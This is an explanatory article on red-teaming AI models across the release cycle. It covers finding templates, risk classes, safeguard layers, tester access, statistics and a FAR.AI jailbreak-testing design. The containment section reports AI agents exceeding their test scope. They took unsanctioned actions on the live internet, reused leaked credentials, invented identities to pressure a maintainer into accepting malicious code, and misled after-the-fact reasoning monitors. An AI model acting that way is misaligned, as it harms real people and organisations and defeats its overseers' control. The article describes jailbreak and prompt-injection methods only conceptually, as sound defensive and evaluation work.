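# Red-team findings in AI models before and after release

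## What a red-team finding is, and what changes at release

AI red teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find out how it fails. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The US National Security Agency brought the idea into computer security in the 1980s. Developers of large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, now run red teams before they release a model and often continue afterwards.

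Red-teaming has no agreed definition. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compared six exercises and found that they differed in their goals, who did the testing and how much the organisers published. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, limits the term to third-party evaluation, which read literally would exclude developers' in-house teams. Majumdar and colleagues propose a broader role, in which red teams ask, before anyone builds anything, whether the problem needs AI at all.

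A red-team finding is a reproducible flaw that someone found by deliberately attacking a system and recorded with the system tested, the type of attacker assumed, the weakness and the harm it allows. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail on one run and work on the next. A finding is reproducible if the attack works again at some stated rate, so someone has to run it more than once.

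### Findings, capabilities, scores and incidents

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of July 2026, could carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the model completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts. This capability is worrying or useful depending on who has the model, but it isn't a flaw. Evaluators often measure capabilities on a helpful-only model, a test version trained to follow instructions with its refusals largely removed, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Similarly, Google's published cybersecurity scores for Gemini 4 Carbon come from runs without guardrails, according to Business Today's *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model for cybersecurity and coding*.

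A capability becomes a red-team finding when a tester shows that a particular attacker can get past the safeguards to use it. The attacker usually does this with a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each, so it matters much more than one that unlocks a single answer. Even a universal jailbreak shows only that the model gave the help. How useful that help was is a question about the model's capability, and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) reports that most red-team exercises stop as soon as harmful text appears, and that their reports rarely compare the text with what a motivated person could have done with a web search.

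Benchmarks are fixed sets of test items with a fixed way of scoring. They make models comparable, which red teaming does badly, but they only cover harms that somebody has already thought of. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that the line between the two has blurred, because automated red teaming now runs large batches of attacks and reports a percentage. This percentage, called the attack success rate, is the share of attempts that succeed for a stated attacker, budget and set of targets, and it means very little without those three details. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) explains why. A red team that tries one successful jailbreak and stops reports an attack success rate of 100%. If it also tries 99 that don't work, it reports 1% for the same model with the same vulnerability.

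Whether a clean benchmark result outweighs a single reproduced failure depends on how rare the harm is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives a threshold harm rate above which the clean result is the stronger evidence and below which no benchmark of feasible size can certify safety. The threshold falls in proportion to the number of test items. As a rough illustration, if a model fails on one prompt in 100, a benchmark of 500 independent prompts will miss the flaw less than 1% of the time, so a clean result is good evidence that the model fails less often than that. If it fails on one in 100,000, the same benchmark will miss the flaw 99.5% of the time. Kaur audited eight evaluation suites and judged them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The same caution applies when a red team finds nothing,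 because testers with little time or access often miss flaws, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns.

An incident is harm that has happened, and it can happen before a model's release. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that in July 2026 its models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

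### A template for the record

The most useful format for recording a finding comes from Microsoft's AI red team, which was formed in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes each attack by system, actor, techniques, weakness and impact.

In an invented example, a housing association is about to launch an assistant that answers tenants' questions and can look up repair tickets. A classifier (a separate, usually smaller model that flags or blocks harmful requests and answers) screens what tenants type. The red team's record might read as follows.

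| Field | What goes in it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The whole application under test | Tenant assistant, test copy of 3 March, ticket lookup connected, classifier on |
| Actor | The person the testers imitate | A tenant with an ordinary account and no technical skill |
| Techniques | The attack, in steps another tester can repeat | Claim over several messages to be helping a neighbour, then ask for the neighbour's open ticket; 14 successes in 20 attempts |
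| Weakness | The fault that makes the attack possible | The lookup has staff permissions, and nothing except the model's judgement protects other tenants' tickets |
| Impact | The harm that follows | The tenant learns a neighbour's phone number and the hours when the flat is empty |

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting at the bottom of this table when planning a test. A team is more likely to find something important if it starts with the harm it fears and works back to possible attacks than if it starts with a favourite attack.

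The template needs some additions. Feffer and colleagues would have the team state the exact model version, the guardrails already in place and the stage of development. These details fit under "system", but people leave them out. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), which describes an automated testing platform, adds a severity grade, the exact prompt and response, and a link to the full conversation. Others need the exact prompt and response to check the claim.

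The "weakness" field should be read most sceptically. In Microsoft's case study of a conventional software flaw, the entry is a precise, catalogued fault. Where the testers got a model to produce illegal content or run a scam, the entry is "insufficient" safety training, which is little more than a restatement that the attack worked. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that testers have little insight into why a given prompt succeeded or which other prompts would. This lack of insight makes a flaw in a model harder to repair than a flaw in the software around it.

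### Four classes of risk

The classes differ in who attacks and who gets hurt.

Misuse risk is the risk that a user gets the model to help with serious harm to others. In one of Microsoft's tests, the red team jailbroke a model so that it would try to scam people, then connected it to speech software to let it talk to victims aloud.

A security risk is the risk that an outsider takes over the system or turns it against its user. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises email. A scammer sends a message with hidden instructions for the assistant to show the user a malicious link. This is a prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content the model reads, such as a web page or email, divert it from the user's task. It works because language models are poor at distinguishing instructions they should follow from material they should only process.

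Privacy risk is the risk that the system reveals personal or confidential data from its training, from its context (the text it is currently working with) or from other users. The housing association's assistant is an example. The person harmed may never have used the product, and the attacker can be anyone.

Safety risk is the risk that a model harms people or property in ordinary use, without an attacker. For instance, it might answer badly when a user in distress mentions self-harm, or overwrite somebody's files during a coding task. Such a finding still comes from a "deliberate attack" in the sense that the tester plays an ordinary user and deliberately steers towards situations where the model might fail. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a well-meaning user comes across it by accident than when someone has worked to extract it, and they complain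 that most research assumes the second case.

Microsoft groups its findings under two headings, security and safety, and puts jailbreaks for illegal content under safety. Readers should check how each company classifies its findings before comparing totals across reports.

The classes also overlap. A prompt injection that makes an assistant forward its user's email to a stranger is a security flaw that causes a privacy harm. The template works well enough for this case because it has separate fields for weakness and impact. Whoever owns the weakness is responsible for the repair, and the impact determines whom to warn. Other cases are harder to classify. If someone jailbreaks a chatbot to get advice on hurting himself, the attacker and the victim are the same person, so the finding could be classed as either misuse or safety.

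### The safeguard stack

A jailbreak has to get past the safeguard stack, not just the model. The stack is the set of layers that limit harm: refusal training, classifiers, monitoring across conversations, account bans and restricted access.

In refusal training, the developer trains the model itself to recognise harmful requests and decline them. The strictness can vary with the user. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, to refuse a wider range of requests from people the company had flagged as potentially high risk.

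Classifiers work alongside the model. On GPT-5.6 Sol, some of them monitor the model's internal activity in sensitive domains and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is generating it. OpenAI also scans certain conversations and blocks outputs that cross its limits. It reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. Safeguards also block some harmless requests, which are called false positives. Because OpenAI knows this happens, it lets users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

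Monitoring across conversations looks for patterns that no single message would reveal. Wang and colleagues argue for judging the whole history, because many realistic harms require the model's cooperation over many turns.

Account bans depend on that monitoring. If a few users send most of the harmful requests, banning them prevents much of the harm. The review can be slow and thorough because it happens after the model has answered, but this also means a ban comes too late when one answer is enough to do serious damage. A ban also fails if the person opens a new account and the developer can't tell it is the same person.

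Restricted access keeps a model's most dangerous abilities from most people. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but reserve its full cyber capabilities for a limited group of testers.

OpenAI argues for layered safeguards on the grounds that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, so a barrier at each step can stop an attacker who has beaten one of them. This is plausible, but it assumes that the layers have different weaknesses. Wang and colleagues point out that if the model's refusals and an external classifier catch and miss the same requests, the second layer may add nothing. They recommend testing each layer alone as well as all of them together. OpenAI runs its standard jailbreak evaluation for GPT-5.6 without the full set of production safeguards, so a successful attack there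 shows a weakness in one layer, and a separate test is needed to find out whether a ChatGPT user could get the same answer.

### From training checkpoint to later updates

Developers release models in steps, and "before" and "after" are only the two ends.

The earliest version of a model that a red team can test is a training checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training. Interest in this stage grew after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). Some outside assessors now get checkpoints too, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

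The next version is the release candidate, which the developer intends to ship. Much pre-deployment testing (testing a model or its safeguards before the intended users get access) is done on this version. The developer's own staff may already be using the model for real work.

The developer then gives a limited group access to the model. For GPT-5.5, this group included nearly 200 early-access partners, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported on 26 June that GPT-5.6 Sol went first to a restricted set of customers at the Trump administration's request. The system card for the general release is dated 9 July. *GPT-5.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that it wanted to learn from the preview whether the safeguards constrain misuse and whether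 legitimate users could still do their work.

At general release, the public uses the production system, which combines the model with safeguards, tools, accounts and monitoring. Some models are released only to approved customers. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a few vetted customers and planned to extend access to all approved customers of one access tier.

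When the developer changes the product, older findings become outdated. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test in which automated attackers tried to extract the model's hidden reasoning. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. Both the model and the safeguards had changed, so the figures don't show which change caused the drop. To learn whether an old finding still holds, someone has to retest the repaired system with the original attack and variants of it.

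Roughly, five things change along the way.

| Stage | Safeguards on | Connected tools | People with access | Time for attackers | What the developer can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoint | Few; isolation does most of the work | Sandboxed | Researchers, a few assessors | Length of the test | Everything |
| Release candidate | Some layers, often tested apart | Mostly simulated | Staff, invited testers | Length of the test | The release itself |
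| Limited access | Most of the stack | Real ones | Selected customers | Length of the preview | Access, customer by customer |
| General release | Full stack | Real ones, plus any that customers add | The public | No limit | Future answers, not past ones |
| Later update | Altered stack | Often new ones | The public | No limit, with old attacks to hand | Future answers, not past ones |

Safeguards can reduce the risk a model poses, while tools can increase it. A classifier in the finished product may block a jailbreak that works on a bare checkpoint, but a model that behaved well in a chat window may become dangerous once it can run code or make payments. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies on isolation and monitoring during training, with no live internet access, and increasingly on the model's alignment and system-level controls once people are using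 it.

Failures too rare for testers to be likely to see before release can occur many times a day once a model has many users. Developers measure how often a failure occurs in real use as its prevalence, usually per 100,000 conversation turns. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 turns in every 100,000 with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. Someone who read 1,000 ordinary turns before release would have about an 8% chance of seeing at least one violation. At a hypothetical ten million turns a day, there would be about 860 violations daily.

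Developers and attackers each have some advantage in time. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours (hours of work on specialised AI chips) searching automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, more than most attackers could afford. Attackers are numerous and have no deadline, but Wang and colleagues note that a real attacker on a hosted product cannot probe without limit, since the company can ban the account or fix the vulnerability in the meantime.

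The developer can undo less at each stage of release. Before release, it can postpone the launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Once the model is a hosted product, the developer can still patch it, ban users or withdraw it, but cannot recall answers that people have already copied or rival models already trained on them. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, anyone with a copy can retrain it for a few steps, which Wang and colleagues consider generally enough to break the safeguards.

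## Setting up a test before and after release

The conclusions a red team can draw from a test depend on how it set the test up. The team should choose its question first, because the question determines most of the other choices.

### The question and the attacker

The question "Is the assistant safe?" is too vague to test. The housing association from the earlier example could instead ask whether a tenant with an ordinary account can get a neighbour's contact details. That question specifies a harm and a person, and it is clear what would count as a yes.

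One reproducible success is enough to show that something can happen. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes such a success as a lower bound on what the system can do. A failed attempt doesn't set an upper bound, because a better attack might have worked. Even the lower bound may not hold in another context. Measuring how often something happens takes more work, because the team needs a sample of attempts that resembles real use.

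The team then has to describe what the attacker knows, what tools and money they have, and what they lose if the developer catches them. If a novice succeeds, anyone better equipped presumably could too, but an expert's success may have depended on skill or access that most people lack. If well-equipped experts fail, an ordinary user probably will too, but a novice's failure is weak evidence about experts.

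A team testing for safety risks has to decide which ordinary users to imitate. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people involved in red teaming in China and found that some risks to vulnerable users went unnoticed until after release. The interviewees' average age was 26, and only two were women. A team like that might not think to test how the assistant handles a confused 80-year-old tenant unless the plan includes it.

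### The version and its safeguards

Testing an early version leaves time to fix problems, but the developer may change the model before release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that a model can change so much in the last 20 business days before release that outside evaluators will have tested a different model. A sensible compromise is to test early and rerun the attacks on the final version, including some that failed the first time, because a late change can also introduce a new vulnerability.

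A test with safeguards off measures roughly the worst the model could do if every defence failed, while a test with them on measures what still gets through. A developer needs both results, because publishing only the second makes the model look less dangerous than it would be after somebody found a jailbreak. Testing the safeguards one at a time, as Wang and colleagues recommend, shows which one is stopping the attack.

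The team should also check that the safeguards it believes are on are actually on. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentator's reading of the company's document, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap that it had not noticed earlier. One quick check is to start and end every session with a prompt that the classifier should block.

### The access given

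Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the answers. They may also get a helpful-only version of the model, its written reasoning, or the ability to turn its classifiers on and off. Black-box access is enough to find dangerous capabilities and jailbreaks, but the results depend heavily on which prompts the testers think of.

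Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals and usually lets testers fine-tune the model, meaning retrain it on their own data. One useful addition is the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model begins its answer with a particular dangerous sentence once in 1,000 tries. A black-box tester needs several thousand samples to estimate that rate, while a grey-box tester can calculate it from the probabilities. Fine-tuning matters most if customers will also be able to fine-tune the model, because a real attacker could then do the same.

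White-box access lets testers see and alter everything inside the model. Researchers have used it on open models to uncover harmful behaviour that prompting missed. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had found no case of external evaluators trying it on a closed model. Developers worry that testers could reconstruct trade secrets or even the weights. Letting testers run white-box methods through an interface, while the weights stay on the developer's servers, partly addresses this concern.

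Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box for large jumps in capability, and white-box when the decision to release depends on the result. They also suggest that developers share information such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the list of safeguards and the results of internal tests. This information can be as little as a yes or no. For example, METR, an independent evaluator, once got OpenAI to attest that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's own. Testers still need access to the model, though, because some hidden flaws are very hard to find from outside even with the full training data.

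### The budget and the stopping rule

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most external evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models from 2025, had one week. Charnock and colleagues think that in three weeks or less, evaluators usually have to rely on existing tools and cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones. A clean result after a week therefore shows only that the evaluators found no obvious flaw.

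Standard evaluations cap how much computing an AI agent, a model that works through a task by itself over many steps, can use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says in summaries of its 2026 work that raising this cap changes the capability the evaluations measure. If a report gives a success rate without the computing limit, the reader can't tell whether the agent couldn't do the task or ran out of computing. AISI has also released a tool that keeps a test running where the results are still uncertain and stops it where they have settled.

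The team should decide before testing when it will stop. It can stop at the first success if it only wants to know whether a jailbreak exists. To measure how often an attack works, it should make a fixed number of attempts, because stopping at the first success inflates the estimated rate. For example, suppose an attack works 10% of the time, and each tester repeats it until it works, then reports one success divided by the number of attempts. Their reports would average about 26%, because lucky early successes produce very high figures.

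Repeating an attack also helps the team interpret failures. If 60 independent attempts all fail, the team can say with 95% confidence that the attack works less than about 5% of the time, because an attack with a 5% success rate would fail 60 times in a row in only about one in 20 tests. This bound applies only to the attack they tried, not to a cleverer one.

### UK AISI's access to OpenAI's biological safeguards

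UK AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025 is a good example of generous access. From May, the institute looked for universal jailbreaks against the safeguards that stop people using OpenAI's models for biological attacks. The work continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, so it included testing before and after release.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the access that testers received. OpenAI gave them prototypes of unreleased safeguards, which they could attack while the safeguards were still easy to change. It also gave them helpful-only models, so they could study a classifier without first having to get past the model's refusals. OpenAI shared its internal policy on biological misuse so the testers could see what it counted as misuse.

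The UK AISI testers could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. When an attempt failed, they could look up the reason and adjust the next one, whereas an outsider sees a refusal and has to guess what triggered it. OpenAI also switched off selected mitigations so that the testers could probe one component at a time, and disabled account bans so that they could fail as often as they needed. UK AISI confirms in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it had non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

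An invented example shows why this is so much faster. Suppose an attacker has to get past three layers, and one approach in 20 works against each. If every failure looks the same, the attacker may have to try 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000, combinations. A tester who can isolate the layers needs at most 20 + 20 + 20, or 60, attempts. Real layers interact, so the saving would be smaller, but still large enough to matter when a release date is close. The two teams also met about once a week. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards after each round and built special configurations for the next, and UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

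The same advantages make the results a poor guide to what an ordinary attacker could do. OpenAI points out that real attackers don't have this access and would find some of the failures much harder to reach. Towards the end of testing, developing a universal jailbreak against the full moderation system took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI infers that its monitoring would probably flag a malicious user who tried the same thing, and that it would eventually ban them.

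This is a reasonable inference, but a test with bans switched off can't confirm it. Confirming it would require measuring how many flags an attacker can collect before losing an account, and how easily they can open another. Most of the flags also come from developing a jailbreak, so someone who copies a finished one from a forum might get an answer before any ban.

### Testing from a public account

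A tester with only a public account, by contrast, can be sure that a customer could carry out any attack that works, because the tester has the same access as a customer. But when an attack fails, the tester usually can't tell whether the model lacked the capability, a classifier blocked it or the attack needed one more try. Charnock and colleagues add that limits on the number of requests may prevent testers from collecting enough attempts for a statistically meaningful result.

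Bans make this worse, because if the company closes the account halfway through, the test ends at a point the tester didn't choose. Even without a ban, the results may stop being representative. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more requests from people it has flagged as potentially high risk, so a tester who is flagged enough may get more refusals than other users do.

Developers can also change a hosted model or its safeguards without announcing it. If an attack worked 14 times out of 20 on Monday and never on Thursday, the developer may have fixed the flaw, changed the model for another reason or restricted the account. A public tester should save dated transcripts and repeat the attack from a second account if the rules allow one. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have lasting access to the same version of a model so that others can replicate their results.

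The terms of service are another obstacle, since they commonly forbid attempts to get round safeguards. A commissioned tester has a contract, often with a non-disclosure agreement and rules of engagement that set out which attacks the developer has authorised. Anyone testing without this permission may risk being sued as well as losing their account.

Legal protection for these testers is patchy. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing. It applies to research into security flaws, and it is unclear whether getting a chatbot to produce dangerous or biased answers counts. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers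 who work in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and that they protect these researchers' accounts from suspension. A malicious user could claim to be a researcher, so account protection needs some form of vetting or appeal.

A developer's promise covers only its own systems. If a test touches another company's website or a real person's data, the tester also needs that company's or person's permission. Testers can avoid most of this trouble by attacking only their own accounts and filling them with invented data.

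### Which configuration supports which claim

The tests described so far range from a model with almost nothing around it to the product as customers use it. In the table, "enforcement" means monitoring that can lead to account bans.

| Configuration | What a successful attack shows | What a failed attack suggests, given a fair budget | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | A helpful-only version has the capability, or, if refusal training is still in place, an attacker can beat the refusals | The model probably can't do the task, or its refusals hold against this attack | Whether any user could get the same help from the product |
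| Model with classifiers | The attack beats these layers together | The layers hold against this attacker | Whether the product's tools or settings offer a way round them |
| Full product, bans off | A complete route exists from the request to the harm | The product resists this attacker even with unlimited tries | How long a real attacker would keep the account |
| Full product with enforcement | A customer could do this at the stated cost in time and accounts | An attacker with these resources would probably give up or lose access | Which layer stopped the attack, and what would happen if it failed |

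People often apply a result from one row to another. A developer might argue from a failed attack on the full product that the underlying model is harmless, or a journalist might report a helpful-only result as something anyone can do at home. A team can't test every configuration thoroughly, so it might look for flaws in the upper rows, where the search is fast, and then try the best attacks in the bottom row to see which still work. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to UK AISI, took a similar approach with ChatGPT Agent in 2025, studying the system through early access and later attacking the released product.

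### Keeping the test contained

When testers switch off a model's safeguards, the test environment has to protect outsiders instead. In 2026, test environments repeatedly failed to do so. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment by exploiting an unknown software flaw. Other cases soon emerged in which the models didn't need to break out because they had open internet access.

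On 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had been comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, in 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into publicly used software by inventing several identities to pressure a maintainer into approving the change, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no real-world harm from these actions, but acknowledges that in several cases this depended on someone being vigilant.

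Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs and 1 of Sol's 35. These aren't reliable failure rates, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, and OpenAI (2026) reports that Sol reused a credential that another lab's agent had left in public.

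UK AISI deliberately switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and gave agents open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. By mistake, it also gave some agents a faulty prompt, which led them to conclude that they couldn't solve the task without going out of scope. The prompt listed permitted and forbidden networks, according to OpenAI, but nobody had told the agents how they could use the open internet. Nobody was watching the runs live, and the misbehaviour began on 25 July, three days before the alert. The institute contained it within about an hour of discovering it.

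Some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions, so AISI doesn't attribute all of the misbehavior to the faulty prompts. It is now adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges, along with monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a run and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. Staff will have to justify internet access each time.

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. The review found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

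All three happened in environments built by Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity evaluations for AI developers. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models were running without their usual classifiers and monitoring, though they weren't helpful-only versions. Anthropic acknowledges that the companies could have checked every internet path beforehand, watched the logs in real time and read the transcripts more thoroughly. OpenAI had a similar case with Irregular, in which a target's invented name happened to match a real website.

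The office of US Representative Casar criticised Anthropic in a letter for missing the earliest of these three incidents for about three months. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. After replaying parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in a biased way. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Evaluators should therefore state the scope clearly, but they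 can't rely on it for containment the way they can rely on a blocked network connection, which works whatever the model believes.

Monitoring that relies on the model's own account has a similar weakness. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them, too, to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught such behaviour.

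According to Reuters, Anthropic briefly paused its internal cyber evaluations of unreleased models. It paused external ones for several weeks and had resumed them by 31 August. Outside partners must now meet set requirements before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards. OpenAI (2026) promised to review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, internet access, isolation, monitoring and stop conditions. Irregular paused the affected evaluations and is preparing a paper on containment.

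Anyone planning a similar test can take some simple checks from these cases. Before the first run, staff can try to reach the internet from every machine the model will use, check whether any invented company name belongs to a real company, and solve the task themselves in the intended way. Someone also needs the authority to stop the test immediately and a list of people to call.

Tighter containment makes a test less realistic. A model that can't download its own tools may do worse than it would for a real attacker, so the result may understate the danger. To address this, testers can supply the tools inside the sealed environment and record which ones were available, so that readers can judge how much the restriction affected the score.

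## Testing safeguards against misuse

A misuse test measures how hard it is to get prohibited help from a model with its safeguards on. The testers choose a set of tasks that the model should refuse and search for a jailbreak that works on most of them. They then check whether the answers would help an attacker, and record how much time and money the search took and how many messages were flagged.

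FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, has published an unusually complete account of one such test in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran the same attacks against four flagship models that were already public: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. Their design is a good guide to the procedure, partly because they measured how often their own scoring was wrong.

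### Why universal jailbreaks matter most

In *State of Jailbreaks*, UK AISI's Xander Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that consistently produces harmful and accurate information. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card says this consistency matters for hacking because meaningful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, as the model tries something, looks at the result and decides what to do next. If every turn needed its own jailbreak, OpenAI argues, the model would do the task worse and the attacker's effort would rise exponentially. An attacker with a universal jailbreak only has to find it once.

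The effort an attack requires may rise exponentially with its length, depending on what happens after a failure. Suppose an attack takes 50 turns and each improvised jailbreak works 90% of the time. If one failure ends the attempt, for example because the developer closes the account, the attacker will complete all 50 turns only about once in 200 attempts. If the attacker can rephrase and try again, the same attack takes about 56 messages, which is hardly a deterrent. The argument that effort rises exponentially is therefore much stronger for a product with effective bans than for one that only refuses requests.

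OpenAI reasons similarly about biology. It worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer of safeguards, because it expects an attacker to need repeated troubleshooting tailored to their work. OpenAI presents this as a hypothesis, and it seems more convincing for novices than for experts. OpenAI's threat model includes experts, and an expert stuck on one step may need only one good answer.

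Testers define universal jailbreaks differently. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain, such as chemistry or hacking. OpenAI asked its private testers to get prohibited output on multiple examples, then tried the successful attacks on longer tasks. Testers who report how many universal jailbreaks they found should therefore state the threshold and tasks they used.

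### Choosing the prohibited tasks

Test tasks should come from a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they want to do and what currently stops them. OpenAI's cyber threat model for GPT-5.6 has three routes to catastrophe: an intrusion into industrial control systems, an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, and a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking. OpenAI believes mid-tier states and criminal groups lack the skills, staff or money to carry out these attacks undetected. The most informative tasks are those where the model's help would make up for one of these shortages. A general explanation of computer viruses wouldn't do that, even though a request for one sounds alarming.

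FAR.AI wrote 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half state a plainly harmful aim, and the other half are technical requests that would be harmful however innocently phrased. FAR.AI tried to exclude technical requests with an obvious legitimate use, because if a model answers one, it's unclear whether the safeguards have failed.

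Outside experts rated the technical requests. They mostly agreed, but less so on chemistry and explosives, where the same procedures and materials often have industrial uses. To check for this problem, FAR.AI sent each request to each model ten times without a jailbreak. In those two domains, the models refused almost every request and, when asked, classed almost every one as harmful. This baseline is worth copying because testers can't learn anything about jailbreaks from a request that the model answers without one.

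### Searching for a jailbreak

Human experts usually look for ways around safeguards by trying an attack, studying how it failed and adjusting it. This finds subtle flaws but makes models hard to compare, because each model is tested with different attacks.

FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks down into 67 techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Of the techniques, 23 carry the harmful request itself, 21 add supporting material around it, 17 change the form of the text or turn it into another medium, and six are follow-up messages for use after the model's first reply. They can be combined in over 100 million ways. FAR.AI drew 1,000 combinations at random and asked one experienced red-teamer to put together another 500.

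Running all 1,500 combinations on every request and all four models would have taken over two million attempts. FAR.AI therefore first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it worked on fewer than four. It tried the remaining combinations on 24 new requests per domain, again requiring success on at least half. It then ran those that passed on the full set of 72, where they had to succeed on at least 75%.

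The screening rejects few effective combinations. One that works 75% of the time has about a 97% chance of passing the first round. One that works only half the time has about a 64% chance of passing, but almost no chance of reaching 75% on the full set. The early rounds save money, and the more expensive final round removes combinations that passed by luck.

OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used methods that learn from earlier attempts, including reinforcement learning. It ran for 700,000 GPU hours, equivalent to one A100 chip running for about 80 years. OpenAI still thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and says it aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort.

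### Checking that the answers are useful

A jailbroken model may stop refusing but still give a vague or irrelevant answer. FAR.AI used three automated graders to catch such answers. One scored how fully the response complied, another how relevant it was to the request, and the third how much of the expected harmful content it contained. FAR.AI compiled the lists of expected content from answers by a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. An attempt counted as a success only if it passed all three graders.

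To check the graders, members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses by hand, then rechecked every disagreement with the graders. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. These errors make the safeguards look better than they are, especially with a pass mark of 75%. If the graders missed successes at that rate throughout, a jailbreak that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73% and fall short of the pass mark.

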